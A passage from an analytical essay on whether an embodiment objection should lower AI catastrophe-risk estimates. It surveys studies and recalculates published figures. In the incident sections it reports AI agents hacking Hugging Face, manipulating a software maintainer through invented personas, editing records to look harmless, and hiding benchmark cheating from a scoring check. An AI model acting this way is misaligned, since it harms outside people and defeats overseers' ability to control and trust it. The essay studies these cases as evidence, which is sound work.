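The physical-action form of the embodiment objection seemed not to apply to misuse, because people who misuse AI can do the physical work themselves. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much untrained people can do with AI advice. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The tasks modelled reverse genetics, in which a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence.

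A random half of the participants could search the internet but not use AI. The other half could also use the leading language models of mid-2025, with the developers' safety filters off. Nobody taught either group the techniques or told them which materials to pick.

Only nine people completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus, four with AI (5.2% of that group) and five without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

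So few people finished that this result can't rule out a benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In an analysis added afterwards, they pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. A modest benefit therefore fits the data better than none, and a very large one looks unlikely for novices using those models.

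A lack of manual skill may have held participants back. Keeping a sample sterile and judging by eye whether cells are healthy are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. But the results for individual tasks only partly fit this explanation. Growing cells was expected to be hard because it depends on such skills, yet 69% of the AI group and 55% of the other group managed it. Participants did much worse at assembling DNA, for which the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Better software could correct those mistakes without a robot.

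So part of the misuse estimate does depend on AI being able to act physically. An attacker without training can do only limited lab work, and an AI system can't do that work instead unless someone connects it to automated equipment. This limit would reduce the estimate most for novices and hardly at all for trained biologists, but forecasts of engineered pandemics give one figure for all attackers.

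The size of that discount is hard to judge from this trial. A real attacker would have to set up a laboratory and join the steps together, which the participants did not have to do. But the participants had only four hours of training in how to use AI, and the models are now more than a year old.

### Persuasion by text

Persuasion tests the competence form, since Mitchell and others trace much of human understanding to bodily experience. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations.

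In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A computer randomly assigned each person a human or AI persuader without telling them which. A control group chatted with an AI system about a nonpolitical topic. The table gives the change in agreement relative to the control group.

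| Human persuaders | Change they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for two days of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place. Their persuasiveness did not improve significantly, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

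The AI's lead over the debaters seems to come from writing more and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters, the strongest human persuaders in the study. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that persuading people requires bodily experience.

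A risk estimate depends on whether the AI changes people's minds, regardless of how it does so. Someone who holds the competence form could still argue that the AI supplied arguments without understanding anybody. The data give this some support, because the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and listeners could hardly tell true claims from false ones.

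The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the persuasive effect wore off. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but nobody has tested that here.

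The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, with at most a pound at stake. A campaign would first have to get millions of people to read long messages from an unknown sender. Hackenburg and colleagues did not study face-to-face persuasion, where having a body might help most. People told the AI what to argue for, so the experiments show a skill that a political party or an AI system could use, but not that an AI system would use it on its own initiative.

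### Agents that attacked real targets

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to persuade real people on its own initiative, and failed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts by seven models. In ten of those attempts, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

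In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also tried to send real people messages and files meant to persuade them to run harmful code. The maintainer refused to approve the change, and AISI has found no resulting harm, though it thinks only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome in several cases.

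One agent's failed attempts are weak evidence, but they're a useful check on the persuasion study. Unlike a volunteer chatting about policy, a maintainer reviewing a stranger's code expects trouble and has something to lose. In takeover scenarios that depend on recruiting people, the AI would have to succeed with people like the maintainer at least some of the time.

Earlier that month, agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the attack lasted six days and that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Satter and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that many of the attackers tried to hide evidence of what they had done.

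The agents needed no robots, and no person ordered the attacks. That supports keeping almost all of the estimate for AI-initiated cyberattacks under the physical-action form. It is much weaker evidence about attacks that cause physical destruction. GovAI found that the main constraint on a catastrophic power grid attack was coordinating many skills, so the cooperation of hundreds of agents is relevant. But these agents were attacking one company, not hundreds of different installations.

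### Where the goals came from

In 2017 MIRI had only a theoretical argument against the motive form, that an AI system might pursue a goal it was given by means its operators never intended. The July incidents are examples of this. AISI attributes its agents' actions to persistence in solving the challenge, and notes that nobody had instructed them to deceive. Deceiving a stranger and leaving messages that invited other agents to collaborate were both useful for the task.

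A defender of the motive form can answer that the goals still came from people, through training and the task, and the evidence mostly supports this. Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the Hugging Face attack for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that the agents kept coordinating after they had found the test answers. That could suggest an aim beyond the test, but iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* reports that they were trying to hide their cheating from a scoring check that did not exist, which is still part of trying to get a good score.

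In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot. A reader suggested that the system was simply trying very hard to finish its task and found secrecy useful. Jaeger could accept this explanation without changing his view, because it doesn't require the agents to have any stake in their own existence, but they still broke into Hugging Face.

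The defender's stronger reply is that borrowed goals have limits. An agent pursuing a test score has no obvious reason to take over a country, and people can set it a different task. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and given no specific instruction against manipulating people. In some runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. Better test design would presumably prevent some of this behaviour, but it might not prevent all of it, since agents also went beyond their task in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

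Neither incident is evidence of an AI system with a lasting ambition of its own. AISI's agents didn't try to break out of the sealed test environment or attack the institute's own systems. Someone who accepts the motive form could still discount any part of a takeover estimate that depends on open-ended ambition. They couldn't discount the whole estimate, because the Hugging Face attack shows on a small scale that AI systems can also come into conflict with people while pursuing goals that aren't their own.

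How much the incidents show depends on what the agents' records reveal about why they acted, and the evidence on this is weaker. AISI can't yet tell when its agents understood that they were acting on real people, or how far they believed the situation was fictional. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, for an outside review of the Hugging Face attack, but limited it to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The reviewers relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts and, as iTnews reports, couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied.

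The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR now wants companies to investigate which "motives" drive such incidents and how training and deployment produce them. The answers would help show whether the behaviour comes from a few badly designed tests or from training agents to finish difficult tasks. AISI's ten runs out of 122 can't settle this, because the test conditions were much more permissive than ordinary use.

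### Robots and vehicles among recorded harms

Incident databases give a rough idea of how often AI already does harm through machines that move. The AI Incident Database collects news reports submitted by the public and experts, and researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have labelled part of it by economic sector. In the database's *CSETv1 Charts*, "transportation and storage" accounts for 28 of the 268 sector labels (about 10%), and for 21 of 174 (about 12%) among incidents that meet CSET's stricter definition of AI harm.

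These figures are an imperfect proxy for robots and vehicles, because the category could include a pricing error in a taxi app and leaves out factory robots. Adding every label for manufacturing and defence raises the figure from 10% to only about 12%.

MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* covers a larger set of 1,600 incidents from the same database. It uses the repository's seven domains, which have no category for physical harm, so it doesn't give the share of incidents involving robots. In an earlier edition, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, the malicious actors domain accounted for 35% of all incidents and 57% of those from 2025. About three-quarters of the incidents in that domain were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation.

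*What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that self-driving vehicles were among the systems that appeared most often in AI incidents before 2023. Since then, fake videos of real people have accounted for more incidents than self-driving vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined.

All of these shares depend on what journalists cover and what people submit. According to the AI Incident Database's analysis of its own press coverage, robots and self-driving cars were among the most prominent groups of reports between 2015 and 2018, when such machines were still a novelty. A driverless car crash is likely to make the news, while most scams never do, so the true share of incidents that involve vehicles may be well below a tenth. The monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, has the same problem because it also draws on news articles.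 *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, therefore tracks each of 14 themes by its share of coverage, which can change even when the number of harms does not.

Robots could still account for much more than a tenth of the deaths, because a fatal crash and a fake advertisement each count as one incident, and CSET notes that incidents involving physical objects are more likely to cause injury or damage. War is the largest gap in the record, with only two of the 268 labels for defence. But even a complete record of attacks by AI-enhanced drones, like those in Ukraine, would add to the share for war and misuse without changing the share for autonomous physical takeover.

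## How far the total falls if the objection is accepted

Recalculating an estimate requires each pathway's share of the total risk, the fraction of that share the objection would block, and the reader's *credence* in the objection (how likely they think it is to be correct). Surveys and models give rough shares, but nobody has measured the blocked fraction for any pathway, so the fractions used here are assumptions.

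If the pathways don't overlap, the new total is

T × (1 − c × (s₁b₁ + s₂b₂ + … + sₙbₙ)).

T is the old total, s and b are the shares and blocked fractions, and c is the credence.

Suppose the total risk is 10%, takeover makes up 50% of it, and the objection, if correct, rules out 60% of the takeover risk and nothing else. Accepting the objection would then remove 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, of the total. Someone certain that the objection is correct should lower the estimate from 10% to 7%. Someone who gives it a 30% chance of being correct should make only 30% of that reduction, which leaves 9.1%.

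Because the three numbers multiply, the proportional fall can't be larger than the smallest of them. At 30% credence, the total falls by at most 30%, even if it consists entirely of takeover and the objection would block all of it. If the objection would block 60% of takeover risk, a fully convinced reader would halve the total only if takeover made up at least 83% of it. Few published totals have a takeover share that high. Carlsmith's 5% does, because it covers only takeover, and the same reader would lower it to 2%.

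### Doubt about the objection

The credence factor comes from a general point about risk estimates. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examined calculations that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, was safe. They argued that such a calculation gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

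P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

In the worked example, the risk is 7% if the objection is sound and 10% if it isn't. At 30% credence in the objection, the total risk is 0.3 × 7% + 0.7 × 10%, which is again 9.1%.

The second term matters most to people with very low estimates. Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is, the risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

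Suppose a critic of AI risk is 95% sure that the motive form of the objection rules out takeover, but would put takeover at 10% if that were wrong. The critic's overall estimate should then be 0.5%, about four times the 0.12% that the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration gave for total existential risk. To reach 0.12% by this argument alone, the critic would have to be almost 99% sure of it. The sceptics presumably had other reasons for their estimate too.

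Ord and colleagues also divide the soundness of an argument into three parts: whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built on it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. For the embodiment objection, the theory might be that minds depend on living bodies, and the model that this dependence stops AI systems from doing what a particular pathway requires. A reader who gives the theory a 60% chance, and the model a 50% chance if the theory is true, should have a credence of 30% in both. Evidence about human brains and bodies can raise the 60% considerably without changing the 50%.

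Having several forms of the objection helps the critic less than it might seem. If the motive and physical-action forms each had a 30% chance of being sound, and were independent, there would be a 51% chance that at least one was. But the physical-action form blocks much less of the risk, so the share of risk the motive form blocks can't be applied to the whole 51%. The motive and competence forms also aren't independent, since both draw on theories that tie the mind to the body.

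### The published figures

The table applies the formula to estimates from earlier sections, assuming the reader is certain that the objection is correct. The 2020 survey of AI safety researchers gave shares but no total, so its rows start from an illustrative total of 10%. In the rows for *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, here called the loss-of-control model, "the rest" means every pathway other than loss of control.

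| Form | Estimate | Blocked fraction (assumption) | Old total | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | 2020 survey, "Superintelligence" scenario | All of that scenario | 10% | 8.2% to 9.0% |
| Motive | 2020 survey, both takeover scenarios | All of both | 10% | 6.4% to 7.0% |
| Motive | 2020 survey, all three misaligned-AI scenarios | All of all three | 10% | About 5% |
| Motive | Peter Wildeford's list of futures | All of unaligned AI | 25.2% | 11.2% |
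| Motive | Loss-of-control model, existential | All loss of control | 11.7% | 6.0% |
| Motive | Loss-of-control model, all catastrophes | All loss of control | 26.0% | 16.9% |
| Competence | Loss-of-control model, existential | 60% of loss of control, 25% of the rest | 11.7% | 6.8% |
| Competence | Loss-of-control model, all catastrophes | 60% of loss of control, 25% of the rest | 26.0% | 16.3% |
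| Physical action | Loss-of-control model, existential | 25% of loss of control | 11.7% | 10.3% |
| Physical action | Loss-of-control model, all catastrophes | 25% of loss of control | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| Motive and competence | Loss-of-control model, existential | All loss of control, 25% of the rest | 11.7% | 4.5% |
| Motive and competence | Loss-of-control model, all catastrophes | All loss of control, 25% of the rest | 26.0% | 12.7% |
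| No single form | Forecasting panel, rapid to slow progress | None, since experts gave both totals | 10% | 2% |

Removing the scenario in which one superintelligent machine seizes the world lowers the 2020 survey's total by only 10% to 18%, depending on whether one uses medians or means. Removing all three misaligned-AI scenarios lowers it by about half, but the motive form of the objection doesn't justify removing all three, because the scenario about easy-to-measure goals doesn't require AI to have aims of its own.

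The same problem affects the loss-of-control model, in which misaligned, power-seeking AI accounts for less than five percentage points. Removing only those points would leave existential risk above 6.7%, not at 6.0%.

Simple deletion could instead remove too little. The modellers assumed that catastrophes are harder to recover from when AI is misaligned, even if people still control it, and 64% of the catastrophes in their model happen in worlds with misaligned AI. If the motive form of the objection rules out misalignment, humanity should recover more often from the catastrophes that remain. If all of these had the modellers' lowest chance of not recovering, 20%, the remaining existential risk would fall from 6.0% to 3.4%.

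The physical-action form of the objection has a much smaller effect. A blocked fraction of 25% means that in one out of four loss-of-control catastrophes, a decisive step needs machines that don't exist, and the AI could find no person to do it instead. Each extra ten percentage points of blocked fraction lowers the 11.7% by about 0.6 points, so readers who disagree with the 25% can adjust the result. For an estimate of extinction alone, a higher fraction is reasonable, because an AI system that killed everyone would also lose the people who keep its power on.

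The fall from 10% to 2% in the last row is the largest in proportion, but it overstates how much of the risk depends on robots, because the slow scenario also removes progress in AI's thinking and assumes a slower pace overall. Optimists and pessimists on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because policy and society have less time to adapt, which would be true even of software that never controlled a robot.

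### Other causes can still strike

The formula ignores overlap between pathways, so the new total is too low. If two independent pathways each have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding both is 25% and the total risk is 75%. Removing one pathway leaves a risk of 50%, but dividing the total equally between them, as the formula would, leaves only 37.5%.

The difference hardly matters for small risks, but nine of the 59 people in the leaders' survey put the risk at 70% or more. If someone who put it at 70% divided the risk equally between takeover and an independent pathway, ruling out takeover would leave 45%, rather than the 35% that halving the total gives.

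The benefit of ruling out takeover therefore depends on the size of the other risks. Removing a 50% takeover risk raises the chance of survival from 47.5% to 95% if the other risks come to 5%, but only from 25% to 50% if they come to 50%. The chance of survival doubles in both cases, but the gain is 47.5 percentage points in the first and 25 in the second.

People seem to find this kind of multiplication unintuitive. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, asked participants to divide an imaginary $100 million among projects against three independent disasters to minimise the chance that any of them happened. In the first experiment, 783 people spread the money too evenly, giving too little to the disasters that humanity was least likely to survive.

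In an example from the same paper, humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one disaster and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% makes the chance of surviving both 3.6% (9% × 40%), while raising the 40% to 80% makes it only 3.2% (4% × 80%). Most people would probably choose the 40-point improvement. The experiment was about spending money, not revising estimates, but it suggests that calculating the objection's effect is more reliable than guessing how reassuring it ought to be.

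In practice, the pathways to catastrophe are rarely independent. If intense competition between AI developers raises the chance of both takeover and misuse, the two risks will tend to occur in the same futures. Removing takeover then lowers the total less than it would if the risks were independent, because misuse is also likely in many of the futures where takeover would have happened.

### A delay is not a prevention

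A shortage of robots may only postpone a catastrophe, so its effect on a risk estimate depends on the period the estimate covers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's figures for the rapid scenario, the median expert put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. If the lack of robots delayed this entire schedule by 20 years, the risk by 2050 would fall by four-fifths, from 5% to 1%. The risk by 2100 would fall by only one-fifth, from 10% to about 8%, assuming the risk in the original schedule rises evenly between 2050 and 2100.

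Those figures assume that no catastrophe can happen until robots are available. If that is true of only half the risk, the estimates fall to 3% by 2050 and 9% by 2100. A critic who uses the physical-action form of the objection needs to give the fraction of risk blocked for a particular date, since a fraction that is right for 2050 could be several times too high for 2100.

A delay can still reduce the risk if people use the time well. The median expert on the same panel gave a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict a model's initial release on safety grounds by 2028, and a 75% chance by 2034. Rules may therefore be stricter if the danger arrives in 2040 than if it arrives in 2030. How much this would help is unclear, because restricting a single release falls far short of controlling a dangerous system.

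This correction matters less for the motive form, because if Jaeger is right, computers of the present kind will never have aims of their own. The competence form falls in between, since models may never gain some of the missing skills but may gain others in the next generation.

### Estimates that already include the objection

Forecasters who have thought about embodiment may already have lowered their estimates because of it. If so, applying the formula to their estimates would count the same doubt twice.

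The reader in the worked example gave the objection a 30% chance and arrived at 9.1%. If new evidence makes this reader certain of the objection, the estimate should fall to 7%. Someone who saw only the published 9.1% and took another 30% off would get 6.4%, which is too low. The 30% should come off the estimate the forecaster would have given if sure that bodies didn't matter, which is 10% here. Surveys don't normally collect that number.

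The Delphi study's figure of about 17% for AI pursuing its own goals probably has this problem, because some of the experts argued that AI has no true goals. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of those who rated this risk gave it no chance for that reason. The others' average would then be about 21%. A reader with 30% credence in the motive form of the objection should reduce that 21% by 30%, which gives about 15%. Reducing the 17% instead would give about 12%.

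People who had never considered the objection therefore have reason to lower their estimates the most. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had discussed a similar objection, and their estimates were already so low that they could not fall much further.

### Pathways that mix

The shares in the formula have to add up to 100%, but many catastrophes would have several causes. Epidemiologists face the same difficulty when they estimate how much disease a change in behaviour would prevent. Their equivalent of the formula is the *potential impact fraction*, the proportion of disease that would disappear if exposure to a risk factor, such as tobacco, fell to a given level while everything else stayed the same.

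*Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost*, a Canadian study, explains why such fractions can add up to more than 100%. Smoking, inactivity and poor diet may all contribute to one person's heart disease, so the calculation attributes the case to all three. *The methodology of quantitative risk assessment studies* warns that researchers generally can't add the fractions for different factors and should check whether one factor acts through another.

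The Delphi ratings can't serve as shares of the total because they add up to over 210%. Saeri and colleagues report more than a 5% chance of catastrophic harm for all 24 risks, and at least 10% for 18 of them.

News coverage makes the mixture harder to see. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that the experts saw about a 20% chance that AI would acquire "dangerous weapons capabilities" or do harm on a scale that might kill millions of people. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* points out that the category of dangerous capabilities also includes harm by malicious people and unintended failures, which the motive form leaves in place. A reader who pictures only an AI system arming itself might miss this and dismiss the whole 20% after accepting the motive form.

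The blocked fraction is harder to estimate when an AI system works through people. Suppose it pays a criminal gang to attack a power grid. If AI had no aims, this attack wouldn't happen, but the gang might find another client or another target. The blocked fraction should include only attacks that wouldn't happen in any form if AI had no aims.

The loss-of-control model counts mixed cases entirely as loss of control, so deleting that category removes too much. If a fifth of the category's 5.7 percentage points came from catastrophes that people would have caused anyway, existential risk would fall to 7.1% rather than 6.0%. The one-fifth share is another assumption, and the modellers don't report how many of their cases are mixed.

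The epidemiologists' condition that everything else stays the same is also doubtful here. If governments accepted the objection and stopped worrying about takeover, they might drop safeguards that also make misuse harder, such as limits on what AI agents may do unsupervised. Without them, the risk from misuse would rise.

### The objector's best case

The calculations so far leave misuse and structural risk mostly unchanged. An objector can reasonably argue that the competence form of the objection should lower these risks too. If understanding the world takes a body, AI without one can't give a terrorist reliable advice, help a general plan a coup, or do enough human work for whole institutions to depend on it.

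Removing all loss of control and half of everything else from the loss-of-control model would leave 3.0% of existential risk and about 8.5% of catastrophe risk. The objector could also dispute the model's 65% chance that someone builds AGI by 2070. Halving that chance would halve the unconditional risk from every pathway, including misuse. The forecasting panel offers some support, since its experts expected far less risk if AI remained only a capable assistant until 2030. But the objector would still have to show that lacking a body would keep AI at that level.

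The answer depends largely on which skills AI systems lack. Systems without bodies have already out-persuaded elite debaters in text conversations and broken into a real company's computers, so it is hard to justify assuming that missing skills block half of the risk from fraud, propaganda and hacking. That assumption is easier to defend for novices who want to make a pathogen, because the laboratory trial found no clear benefit from AI advice, although it used models from mid-2025.

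Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* describes catastrophes in which AI never takes over. People might use obedient AI in an unusually destructive war, use AI tools to make a totalitarian state permanent, or automate the research behind new superweapons. These cases are a good answer to the view that AI without aims is safe, but a weaker answer to the competence form of the objection, because they involve extremely capable AI.

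For structural risk, the blocked fraction could be negative. The forecasting panel included errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure among the causes it most often expected for smaller disasters, and a system that understands less will presumably make more of these errors.

Suppose misuse and structural risk each make up half of the 16.9% catastrophe risk that remains without loss of control. If accepting the competence form of the objection halves misuse risk but raises structural risk by a third, the total is 15.5%, not the objector's 8.5%. That increase in structural risk may be too large, because the forecasters were considering events that kill as few as 50 people, and a software error is far less likely to kill a tenth of humanity than to kill 50.

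Whether structural risk rises or falls depends on what companies and governments believe about the technology. If they recognise that AI doesn't understand the world, they will give it less to run, and the risk will fall as the objector expects. If they trust it anyway, the risk will rise, because they will hand over power grids and military warning systems to software that isn't good enough to run them.
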